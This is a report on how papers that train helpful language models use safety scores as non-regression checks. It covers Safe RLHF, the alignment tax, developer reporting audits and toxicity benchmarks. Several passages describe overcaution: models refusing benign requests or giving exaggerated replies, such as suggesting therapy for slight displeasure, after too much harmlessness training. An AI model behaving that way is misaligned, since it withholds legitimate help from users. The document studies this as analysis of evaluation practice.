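# Safety metrics as non-regression checks in papers on training helpful language models

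## Safety as a goal, a constraint or a check in training

A safety non-regression check compares a language model's safety scores before and after training, only to show that safety did not fall. It appears mostly in papers whose main claim is that a model has become more useful, better at following instructions or better at reasoning. These papers report that their method left harmlessness unchanged, meaning the model's tendency not to give dangerous, abusive or otherwise harmful output. How much the check can establish depends first on the role safety played in training. One developer may penalise harmful answers at every step while another measures harm only once the model is finished, and the two models can still get the same score.

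### The stages of post-training

Developers build a chat model in two phases. In the first, pretraining, they train a network on a very large amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, gives the example of a quiz question, which a base model may follow with more quiz questions because one usually follows another in its training text. The second phase, post-training, covers everything done afterwards to turn the base model into an assistant. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of methods for detecting a model's training data, describes the usual recipe as three stages.

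Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first and trains the model to imitate example answers to prompts. Preference optimisation follows, using pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which a person or another model preferred. Its common form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that training changes) to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model.

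In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and receives a reward for each. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program sets the reward by checking whether a mathematical answer is right or whether code passes its tests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a reward model, a second network trained on human comparisons to predict which answer people would prefer. RLHF is older than DPO, which also uses preference data, and takes more compute.

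The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes a shift from fairly simple instruction tuning to explicitly multi-stage systems. Each stage ends with a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, so the "before" model in a non-regression check can be the base model, the SFT checkpoint or the checkpoint from one stage earlier. That choice can determine whether the check shows a drop in safety.

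### Why helpfulness and harmlessness conflict

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic collected separate data on helpfulness and harmlessness for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model and chose between two answers at every turn. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help with text-based tasks and picked the better answer. For the harmlessness data, they deliberately tried to make the model misbehave, a practice called red-teaming, and picked the more harmful answer. The team then trained preference models, which are networks that predict which of two answers a worker would favour.

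A preference model trained only on the helpfulness data did far worse than chance on the harmlessness data, and the reverse was also true. If the two qualities were unrelated, accuracy would have been near 50%, so a result well below that means the two standards disagree about the same answers. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. The fuller, better organised answer is judged more helpful, while the refusal is judged more harmless.

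At its extreme, the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness produces a model that is harmless but useless because it refuses everything. Bai and colleagues ran into a mild version of this. At an earlier stage of their project, many models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who had voiced the slightest displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had trained too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A model can probably score very well on red-teaming prompts by answering "I can't answer that", which only requires it to recognise a harmful request and is easier to learn than being helpful. The data made the problem worse because workers had marked the more harmful answer of each pair, so the model learned what to avoid but saw little of what a good reply to a harmful request looks like. The team partly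 fixed the problem by raising the share of helpfulness prompts.

A single number for safety is ambiguous. A higher refusal rate (the share of requests that a model declines) is good when the requests are harmful, but it means over-refusal when they are harmless.

The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness varies with the size of the model and the test used. Bai and colleagues found that larger preference models could learn both standards at once. When they multiplied the weight on harmlessness by ten, accuracy on helpfulness dropped by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% in one with 52 billion. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026), reward models trained on helpfulness data did best on standard helpfulness tests, but those trained on harmlessness data did better on adversarial helpfulness tests, which penalise answers that look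 useful but are imprecise or misleading. Training on both kinds of data at once still produced tension inside the reward model.

### Four roles for safety

A paper can make safety part of the training objective, a constraint, part of the data, or a score it reports afterwards. This choice determines what a bad safety measurement can change.

Safety is part of the objective when the training signal itself rewards harmlessness. Bai and colleagues trained their main assistants on both kinds of comparison, and for preference models they also tried an explicit weighted sum:

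L_total = L_helpfulness + λ · L_harmlessness

Here L is a loss, which training tries to reduce, and λ is a fixed weight, set to 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 in turn. *Constitutional AI* (2022) also aims for both helpfulness and harmlessness, but it starts with an assistant trained only for helpfulness and uses feedback from an AI model to make it harmless as well. With a fixed weight, though, the sum of the losses can fall even as harmlessness gets worse, if helpfulness improves enough.

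A safety constraint sets a limit on harm, and training pushes the model back whenever it exceeds that limit, however much more helpful it becomes. Safe RLHF, the subject of the next part, works this way. Many RLHF recipes also include a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which discourages the model from moving its output probabilities away from those of the starting model. This penalty is easy to mistake for a safety constraint, but it restrains drift in every direction and has no term that measures harm.

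Safety can enter training as examples in the data mix. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, includes 110,983 safety and non-compliance prompts in an SFT set of 939,344, or about 12%. When the 8-billion-parameter model was retrained without the safety datasets, its safety average fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other skills stayed roughly the same. But once the mix is fixed, the procedure cannot adjust if the safety examples turn out to be too few.

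Safety data can also be present in one training stage and missing from the next. In *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the same institute's later model family, safety prompts make up about 4% of the SFT data for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and about 6% of the DPO prompts. The reinforcement learning data that follows covers only mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, so safety scores can only be used to check that stage's effect on safety.

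In the OLMo family, safety first appeared in this last role, as a score measured after training. The first *OLMo* (2024) reported results on ToxiGen, a toxicity test, and TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, for the model before adaptation, after SFT and after DPO, and both improved. Such a score can still influence a model indirectly if developers use it to choose between checkpoints. But one comparison of DPO learning rates in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) ranked checkpoints by an average that left out safety, so safety scores could not affect that ranking.

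### Safe RLHF: a limit that acts during training

Dai and colleagues had workers mark an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, including violence, privacy violation and self-harm. The workers then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Separating the two judgements made the workers more consistent. They agreed with one another 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they had to give one overall preference.

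Two networks learn from these labels. The reward model R gives higher scores to more helpful answers, and the cost model C gives higher scores to more harmful ones. C is also trained to score harmful answers above zero and harmless answers below zero.

Ideally, every answer the model could ever give would have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, so Dai and colleagues replace it with a condition on the average. In the notation of *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), a later paper that builds on the method:

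maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ d

Here x is the prompt, y is the model's answer, E is the average over training prompts and the model's answers, and d is the limit. Dai and colleagues set the limit at 0 in the first round of training and at −3 in the second and third. The lower limit required the model's answers to be, on average, well within the harmless range.

To enforce the limit they use a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which works as a price on harm. Training raises the combined quantity R − λ(C − d). After each update of the model, the procedure also updates the price:

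ln λ_new = ln λ_old + α · λ_old · (average cost − d)

The step size α controls how fast λ changes. While the average cost exceeds the limit, the bracketed term is positive and λ rises. Once the average cost drops below the limit, λ falls.

A small example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose that d = 0, α = 0.1 and λ starts at 1, and that the model can answer a borderline request in two ways. The full answer is helpful but harmful, with a reward of 4 and a cost of +2. The guarded answer has a reward of 1.5 and a cost of −0.3.

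| Point in training (invented numbers) | Average cost just measured | λ | Full answer, R − λC | Guarded answer, R − λC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.80 |
| After update 1 | +2 | 1.22 | 1.56 | 1.87 |
| After update 2 | +1 | 1.38 | 1.24 | 1.91 |
| After update 3 | −1 | 1.20 | 1.60 | 1.86 |

At the start, the harmful answer scores higher, so training makes it more likely. The average cost of +2 is above the limit, so the logarithm of λ rises from 0 to 0.2 and λ becomes 1.22, which is enough to reverse the order of the two answers. The second measurement is still above the limit, so λ rises further. By the third, the model is within the limit and λ falls back to 1.20, which gives helpfulness relatively more weight. The real runs used a smaller step size, 0.01 in the first round and 0.04 afterwards, and took the measurement from a moving average of the cost model's outputs.

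The paper compares its changing multiplier with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high weights improved one quality but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4 still judged Safe RLHF's answers to be better. Over three rounds, the share of answers that human labellers marked as harmful fell from 53.08% in the starting model, Alpaca-7B, to 2.45%, and human ratings of helpfulness rose. These gains are not due to the multiplier alone, because each round also added new preference data, and the second and third added prompts from fresh red-teaming. The team also built the evaluation set itself, partly from held-out red-teaming prompts of the same kind.

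Even a true constraint guarantees less than its formula suggests. It limits the average cost, so many very mild answers can offset a few very harmful ones. It also relies on the cost model's scores for harm, and in the second and third rounds the cost model classified about 85% of test answers correctly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee that the finished model satisfies the limit, and proposes a version in which the limit holds with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) summarises another successor, which constrains the whole distribution of costs and not only the mean. Implementations also differ. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) caps the multiplier, so the penalty for harm cannot rise indefinitely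 however long the violation lasts.

### The check after the fact

A non-regression check has a much simpler formula:

S_new ≥ S_old − δ

S is a safety score on which higher is better, and δ is the non-inferiority margin, the largest fall in S that still counts as "no worse", fixed in advance. If the metric is instead an unsafe rate, the share of harmful requests on which the model gives harmful help, the new rate may exceed the old one by at most δ. Papers usually don't state δ, so readers have to infer it from words such as "comparable" or "maintained". A sensible δ depends on the size and noise of the test.

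In Safe RLHF, a breach of the limit changes the next training update. In a non-regression check, developers compute S_new only after the weights are final. If the inequality fails, they can report the drop in safety, discard the checkpoint, or add safety data and train again, but they have to make that decision themselves because the check isn't part of the training procedure.

Another difference is that Safe RLHF sets an absolute limit on cost, whereas the check compares a model with its predecessor. A model that gives harmful help on 40% of harmful requests both before and after training passes the check even with δ = 0.

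When each training stage is compared only with the one before it, small permitted losses can also add up. The safety average of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model was 93.1 after SFT, 87.2 after DPO and 85.5 after the final reinforcement learning, while its average over the whole test suite rose from 60.6 to 65.1. Lambert and colleagues did not frame these figures as a pass-or-fail test. If each stage were allowed to lose up to 6 points, however, DPO would pass with a fall of 5.9 and reinforcement learning with a fall of 1.7, but their combined loss of 7.6 points would fail. The final model still scored about ten points above Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's assistant built on the same base model, so whether 85.5 counts as a regression or a good result depends on which model it is compared with.

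### The alignment tax

An early paper with a check of this kind reported better alignment with users' wishes as its main result and checked for a loss of capability rather than safety. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from its base model GPT-3 in three steps. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations written by human labellers, trained a reward model on the labellers' rankings of several answers to a prompt, and then used a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), to raise the reward. Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters.

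The team also ran standard language benchmarks. Models trained with plain PPO scored below GPT-3 on SQuAD and DROP, which test question answering about a passage, on HellaSwag, which tests choosing a plausible continuation, and on translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss of capability from alignment an "alignment tax", and worried that a high tax would give people a reason to use unaligned models.

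What they did next separates their check from one that only reports. They changed the training objective, mixing in updates that raise the probability of ordinary pretraining text:

objective = reward − β · (KL penalty) + γ · (log-probability of pretraining text)

The coefficients β and γ set the strength of the two additions. The new term was added to the training method because the check had found drops in benchmark performance. It reduced the drops on all the affected benchmarks and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, although DROP, SQuAD and translation still lagged behind. Raising β, the simpler remedy, lowered reward considerably and never fully restored performance on DROP and SQuAD.

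Harmlessness was less of a training goal in the same project. Labellers put helpfulness to the user first during training, but the researchers told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about". Harmlessness was therefore mostly a measure for the final evaluations, and the toxicity results were mixed.

Bai and colleagues looked for this alignment tax a month later and found that it depended on model size. After training for helpfulness and harmlessness, small models did worse on a wide range of language tests. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained no worked examples and did about as well as before when it did. The paper calls such gains "alignment bonuses". In today's helpfulness-focused papers the roles are reversed, with capability as the goal and researchers checking whether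 training has reduced safety.

### The case for only checking

One good reason to leave safety as a check is that training for it can cause over-refusal. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which adding safety demonstrations made Llama models safer but also made them refuse benign requests excessively. Bai and colleagues had seen a similar effect in their early models. A check doesn't train the model to refuse. This advantage holds only if the check also counts refusals of harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refuses more of everything will look like an improvement.

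Experimental control is another reason. A researcher who wants to know whether a new form of DPO improves reasoning learns less from a run that also changes the safety data, since either change could explain the result. The Tülu 3 experiments suggest that reasoning and safety can often be studied separately. Lambert and colleagues call their safety data "generally orthogonal" to the rest, based on the run without it. They also removed other datasets, which tests whether data for helpfulness harms safety. The safety score rose from 93.1 to 95.2 without the real user conversations from the WildChat dataset, to 93.9 without the synthetic "persona" data for mathematics, coding and instruction following, and to 93.5 without the mathematics data. If these small differences are more than noise, these datasets reduce safety slightly. But all three runs kept the safety examples in the mix, so they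 don't show what happens when a paper's training data contains none.

Cost and context are also reasons to use safety as a check. Safe RLHF needs a second set of labels, a cost model and repeated red-teaming, and Dai and colleagues describe the expense as substantial. It may also be too early to decide what counts as harm while a method is still being studied. Ouyang and colleagues stopped asking labellers whether an output was potentially harmful because answering required too much speculation about how the output would eventually be used. For example, toxic text is harmful when it comes from a customer-facing chatbot but might help somebody train a toxicity filter.

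On this view, a method paper covers part of the safety work and whoever deploys the model does the rest. Relying on deployers is the weak point, because many of these papers come with weights that anyone can download, and Latif and colleagues argue that nobody can assume that users of open models will add their own safeguards. If they add none, users get the behaviour that the check measured.

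## How often papers report safety, and in what role

Researchers have counted how often companies publish safety results when they release well-known models, by reading the accompanying technical reports, blog posts and model cards (short documents on a model's training, tests and limits). In one count, almost half of the releases had no safety figures. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for papers that propose a training method, where most non-regression checks appear.

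### Safety results in 29 model releases

Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024), in *SafetyPrompts*, reviewed 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models, then looked at which ones developers use. They started from the top 50 entries on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard on 25 July 2024. Arena ranks chat models using more than a million user votes between two answers. The 50 entries came from 29 releases, since a release can contain several versions of a model. All 29 releases came from companies, and 13 had weights that anyone could download.

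Developers reported at least some quantitative safety results for 16 of the 29 releases (55%) and none for the other 13. For 11 of the 16, they used undisclosed data of their own, either alone (three releases) or with open datasets (eight). They used only open datasets for the remaining five, so outsiders could repeat the full published safety evaluation of at most five of the 29 releases. A score on private questions can still show whether a model changed between two checkpoints, but readers who can't see the questions can't judge how hard they were or how informative a stable score is.

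The releases that Röttger and colleagues describe by name range from seven open datasets to no mention of safety:

| Safety results published at release | Releases |
|---|---|
| Results on seven open safety datasets | Gemma 2 |
| Results on open datasets including WildChat and XSTest | Claude 3.5 |
| Results only on the developer's private data | Llama 3, Qwen 2, Phi 3 |
| Safety measures described, no figures | GPT-4o |
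| Safety not mentioned | Yi-Large, Reka Core, Mixtral, Command R |

GPT-4o was the strongest model in the group. The count covers only release documents, so a company that reported no figures in them may still have run tests and kept the results private or published them later.

Developers used only 14 of the 144 open datasets, and six of those appeared in one release each. The most common was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats falsehoods that many people believe. It appeared in eight releases, the bias test BBQ in six, and ToxiGen, RealToxicityPrompts and a set of red-teaming prompts from Anthropic in three each. All five date from 2020 or 2022, although more than two thirds of the 144 datasets came out in 2023 or later. Researchers had built 112 of the 144 for evaluation, so a shortage of tests can't explain the gaps.

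Röttger and colleagues count TruthfulQA as a safety dataset, but developers often presented it as a capability test. Some of the 16 releases may therefore be included partly because of a score that their developers never described as a safety result. A count limited to harmlessness tests would probably be lower than 16.

### How much detail developers give

A simple yes or no treats one unexplained percentage and a full safety evaluation as the same thing. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, a paper for the ICML 2026 conference, graded the amount of detail instead. They collected 186 reports that developers had published with a model and 248 sources from after release, 211 of which came entirely from third parties. Annotators scored each report from 0 to 3 on seven topics:

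- 0: no evaluation.
- 1: a vague mention, such as a statement that the developers check for the problem.
- 2: a concrete result with little about the method, such as a percentage on a named benchmark.
- 3: enough detail for a reader to understand the result and put it in context.

By this standard, a typical non-regression check that reports one toxicity score without describing the set-up would get a 2. The topic closest to harmlessness is "sensitive content", which includes hate speech and targeted violence. The other six topics are bias, unequal performance across groups, privacy, environmental impact, financial costs, and the working conditions of data labellers and content moderators.

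First-party reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64. A regression controlling for factors such as organisation type and year found the same gap on all seven topics. But some of the gap comes from how the sources entered the sample. Reuel and colleagues found third-party studies by searching for evaluations of each topic, while a developer got a zero for every topic its report left out. The high third-party score means that outsiders who evaluate a topic usually describe their work well, but not that they evaluate everything developers leave out. They mostly evaluate popular models from the United States and China.

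The paper describes a decline in reporting over time, especially on environmental costs and bias. Its quarterly scores for release-time reports, averaged by year and weighted by the number of models, show that sensitive content followed a different course:

| Year of release | Models | Sensitive content | Bias | Environmental costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 1.12 | 0.94 | 1.71 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
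| 2024 | 74 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| 2025, first three quarters | 47 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.23 |

Reporting on environmental costs fell sharply, while the score for sensitive content fell slightly but varied widely between quarters. It was 0.55 in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.36 in the third. In a sample of providers, Google averaged 2.0 for sensitive content and Mistral 0.45. Some of the change happened within companies. Meta reported bias and harm evaluations in detail for OPT, LLaMA 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release.

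These scores measure how much developers wrote about a test, not how good the test was. A developer could get a 3 by fully describing an easy benchmark that nearly every model passes. Reuel and colleagues also left out evaluations that developers ran jointly with bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and METR, because those covered other areas, such as biosecurity. A company that moved its effort from bias tests to tests of dangerous capabilities would therefore score lower, even if it did more safety work overall.

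### Newer counts, from 2026

Developers of leading models in 2025 still reported far fewer safety results than capability results. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists which of nine capability benchmarks and nine safety and responsible-AI benchmarks developers reported for seven models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The capability table has 36 of 63 possible entries filled, and the safety and responsible-AI table has five of 63. Only Claude Opus 4.5 has results on more than two of the safety and responsible-AI benchmarks, and only GPT-5.2 has a result on StrongREJECT, which tests for harmful answers to adversarial requests.

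The count includes only nine named safety and responsible-AI benchmarks, and Stanford HAI points out that the companies also run internal evaluations and red-teaming. A developer with a long safety report based on its own tests would have an empty column. The five entries can't be compared with the 16 of 29 from 2024 to show a trend, because Röttger and colleagues counted private tests and this table does not. The entries do show that readers can rarely compare two leading models on the same published safety test, while such comparisons are routine for capability.

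A broader measure fell in the same period. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores companies on how much they disclose about their models, including basic facts and training data. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The set of companies changed between editions, which may explain part of the drop, but among the six companies scored every year, Meta and OpenAI also went from first and second place to fifth and sixth, while AI21 Labs and Anthropic moved up to the top two. The index covers much more than safety testing, so it mainly shows that disclosure in general can decline.

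### Why developers leave results out

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from for-profit and non-profit developers in September 2025 and kept them anonymous. One, from a company, said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said bias was not a priority at the time and that, given the political climate, "it's something we downplay". Another said companies don't report environmental costs because they don't want to look bad.

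Toxicity gets more attention for commercial reasons. One interviewee said businesses worry about damage to their reputation and are therefore "very focused on toxicity", which already has a place in corporate risk management. Bias and unequal performance are less closely tied to reputation. This fits the scores, in which sensitive content was on average the most consistently reported topic. The safety score a company publishes is therefore likely to cover failures that would embarrass it, which are not necessarily the most harmful ones.

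Other interviewees gave practical reasons. One called designing new evaluation frameworks "incredibly time consuming", and a non-profit developer lacked the staff to run social impact evaluations. Ten interviews, mostly from Europe and North America, are not enough to show how common each reason is. The interviews also concern organisations that release general-purpose models. A university group publishing a new form of DPO has no product to protect, so limited resources and the habits of its field probably matter more.

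Selective reporting of non-regression checks would make safety drops look rarer than they are. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that developers have incentives to present their systems favourably and may choose what to disclose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 teams compare safety before and after training and 30 find a drop. If all 70 teams that find no drop publish their results but only 15 of the other 30 do, then 70 of the 85 published checks (82%) show no drop, compared with 70% of all checks. The interviews make such filtering plausible, but none of the audits measures it.

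Making a safety score compulsory might not solve the problem. The same paper discusses "safetywashing", in which an organisation appears safe by meeting formal metrics that do little for actual safety. Reuel and colleagues likewise warn that publicising gaps could encourage superficial compliance. In at least one prominent case, peer review led to fuller reporting. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek added details about its reasoning model R1, including its training data and safety, in response to reviewers at the journal *Nature*. Lewis Tunstall, one of the reviewers, said that without a norm of sharing such information it becomes "very hard to evaluate whether these systems pose risks or not".

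### The missing count of method papers

Existing surveys of the literature do not count how many papers on instruction tuning, preference optimisation or reasoning training measured harmlessness before and after training. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examined 69,290 abstracts from ten major conferences between 2020 and 2025 to find the share of research about safety, ethics and race. This method would miss a paper on mathematical reasoning with a toxicity score in its appendix, because the abstract is about mathematics.

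Other reviews select their papers from safety research, so they exclude the papers this report covers. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) compares 31 papers that introduced safety benchmarks with 382 other papers on the same safety topics. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a systematic narrative review, included only studies that addressed at least one of eight streams of evidence about evaluation and safety. Neither review can show how often researchers outside the safety field run safety tests.

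*Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* reviewed health-care systems in which a language model looks up documents before it answers. Of about 157 studies, 45 (28.7%) reported a formal safety evaluation. "Safety" meant different things across studies, from checks on drug contraindications to the blocking of harmful content. The percentage doesn't apply to training papers, because these studies concern retrieval. But the review shows that such a count is feasible and would require deciding what qualifies as a safety test.

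The closest evidence on everyday fine-tuning comes from *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), a paper on restoring safety to fine-tuned models. To choose models for its experiments, the team collected 2,688 fine-tuned versions of four small models from Hugging Face, a site where people share models. A keyword filter kept 1,298 model cards. A language model then read each card and answered whether it documented the task, the training method, the dataset, and any safety-related intent or measures. The number of cards with a "yes" was:

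| What the card documents | Cards | Share of 2,688 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 1,067 | 39.7% |
| Training method | 1,060 | 39.4% |
| Dataset | 362 | 13.5% |
| Safety-related intent or measures | 147 | 5.5% |

For the larger Llama-3.1-8B, 324 of 3,353 model cards (9.7%) had a safety statement. Even these small shares overstate the attention to protecting users, because removing refusals can count as a "safety-related intent". For example, *Safety Direction Adapter* lists one of the models chosen for its experiments as having a safety note, although the model's makers had deliberately removed its refusals. On the other hand, the count misses safety tests that weren't mentioned on the card, and the judge was a small model that may have misread some cards. The count covers only statements on model cards, so it doesn't measure how often models are tested for safety or how often research papers report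 safety.

### What the usual benchmarks include

The standard benchmarks are one likely reason why many method papers would contain little about harmlessness. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes an early phase in which developers judged preference-trained models mainly by the quality of their chat, often against GPT-4. The field later added tests of more skills. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of alignment methods, lists the common benchmarks. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, and MT-Bench has 80 multi-turn conversation questions. The Open LLM Leaderboard combines six tests, which cover common sense, general knowledge, mathematics and truthfulness (TruthfulQA).

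A paper that uses this set reports one score that Röttger and colleagues would count as safety, TruthfulQA, and none for harmlessness. The survey also lists RewardBench, which has a safety category but tests reward models rather than the finished assistant. A paper can therefore follow its field's normal practice fully without ever giving its model a harmful request. A future count of papers that report safety would depend heavily on whether TruthfulQA qualifies as a safety benchmark.

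### Twelve papers, coded by role

The twelve works below show what such a count would have to distinguish. They were chosen for variety rather than at random, so they can't be used to estimate a rate for the field. The training methods or safety results of seven came up earlier, and the other five need a short introduction.

The abstract of the first *DeepSeek-R1* preprint (2025) is about reasoning, and its main result is performance comparable to OpenAI's o1. A later version explains the training in more detail. The developers began with a small set of conversational examples, applied reinforcement learning, returned to supervised fine-tuning with both reasoning and other data, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning. That last round was meant to improve helpfulness and harmlessness while refining the model's reasoning. A count based on abstracts would miss that safety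 was part of the training objective.

*AMoPO* (2025) proposes a way to optimise several preferences at once without a reward model. Its appendix contains the instructions GPT-4o follows to judge whether an answer is safe. An answer fails for hate speech, illegal activity, bias or any curse word. More swearing would therefore reduce measured harmlessness, which would not happen in a test that counts only help with dangerous tasks.

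In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), researchers trained adapters (small sets of added weights) for separate domains and evaluated each on its own domain's benchmarks. The twelve headline benchmarks include tests of coding, instruction following and office automation. The paper reports further evaluations of the same checkpoints later, so the table codes only the headline tests.

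*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) mainly examines whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards preserves safety. It covers capability only briefly, as helpfulness-focused papers usually do with safety, reporting three mathematics benchmarks as a "sanity check" that reasoning did not get worse.

In the table, a dash means that the place named in the last column gives no safety score or no comparison.

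| Paper | Role of safety | Safety metric | Compared with | Where safety appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues (InstructGPT) | Measured after training | Toxicity | GPT-3 | Final evaluations |
| Bai and colleagues | Training objective | Accuracy of preference models on harmlessness data | Preference models trained only for helpfulness | Title and main results |
| Dai and colleagues (Safe RLHF) | Constraint | Share of answers that people mark as harmful | Alpaca-7B, the starting model | Title and main results |
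| *OLMo* | Measured after training | ToxiGen and TruthfulQA | The model before adaptation and after SFT | Results by stage |
| Lambert and colleagues (Tülu 3) | Training data, then measured | Average of safety tests | The previous stage, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Results by stage |
| *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, comparison of DPO learning rates | None in this comparison | – | – | Absent from the average used for ranking |
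| Ettinger and colleagues (Olmo 3) | Training data in SFT and DPO, measured after reinforcement learning | Average of safety tests | Earlier checkpoints | Training data and results |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, first preprint | Not part of the headline claim | – | – | Absent from the abstract |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, later version | Training objective in the last stage | – | – | Description of training |
| *AMoPO* | One of the qualities judged | Safe or unsafe, judged by GPT-4o | – | Appendix |
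| *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* | Main research question | Harmfulness scores from two automatic judges | The model before reinforcement learning | Main results |
| *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* | None in the headline tests | – | – | Absent from the headline tests |

Safety plays very different roles in the four table entries from the Allen Institute for AI (the OLMo papers and Tülu 3). Whether a developer cares about safety is therefore a poor predictor of the role safety plays in a particular experiment.

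Some comparison models are also much easier to beat than others. GPT-3 had received no training to be harmless, while Tülu 3's previous stage had already received safety training that further training could undo. Simply counting the papers that report safety would give both comparisons equal weight. It would also hide differences between metrics, since "harmlessness" can mean less toxic text, fewer falsehoods or no swearing.

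## Toxicity, bias and truthfulness scores

The oldest tests still in use for non-regression checks measure toxic language, social bias and the repetition of popular falsehoods. In each test, the model writes or picks answers to a set of prompts, a scorer grades them, and a formula combines the grades into one number. RealToxicityPrompts, ToxiGen, BBQ and TruthfulQA contain few or no requests for help with a dangerous task, so a model can become more willing to give such help while all four scores stay the same.

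### RealToxicityPrompts

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) measures how often language models continue ordinary web text with something toxic. Its 100,000 prompts are the first halves of sentences from web pages linked on Reddit, with 25,000 sentences taken from each of four bands of toxicity. The model continues each prompt 25 times, by up to 20 tokens each time, with some randomness so that the continuations differ.

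The scorer is Perspective, an online classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that gives each text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Gehman and colleagues count a score of 0.5 or more as toxic and report two numbers:

expected maximum toxicity = average over prompts of the highest of the 25 scores

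toxicity probability = share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation among the 25

For non-toxic prompts, GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 48%. GPT-3's scores were almost the same, at 0.52 and 50%. For toxic prompts, each model produced at least one toxic continuation for nearly nine prompts in ten.

GPT-2 could get these figures even if only a small share of its continuations were toxic. If every continuation had the same independent chance p of being toxic, the toxicity probability over 25 continuations would be 1 − (1 − p)^25, which is 48% when p is only 2.6%. With five continuations per prompt, the same p would give about 12%. This is only a rough guide because real prompts differ in risk, but toxicity probabilities from two papers are comparable only if both drew the same number of samples per prompt.

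Insults, slurs, threats and swearing raise the score. A calm explanation of how to poison someone contains nothing rude, so it scores as non-toxic, just as a refusal does. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of how researchers have used the tool, reports that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text. That is enough for 20 tokens, but a chat model's answer can easily be longer, and abuse beyond the limit would not affect the score.

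Some harmless text also raises the score. In Jigsaw's own early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Errors differ by language. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and its English equivalent scored 0.97. When Gehman and colleagues judged 100 GPT-2 outputs by hand, they agreed with Perspective on 80%.

RealToxicityPrompts also uses a dated format, the sentence fragment. Röttger and colleagues found that chat-style prompts have mostly replaced fragments in safety datasets, because fragments suited earlier models that only continued text. To run the benchmark on an assistant, researchers may wrap the fragment in an instruction, and the wording of that instruction can determine the result.

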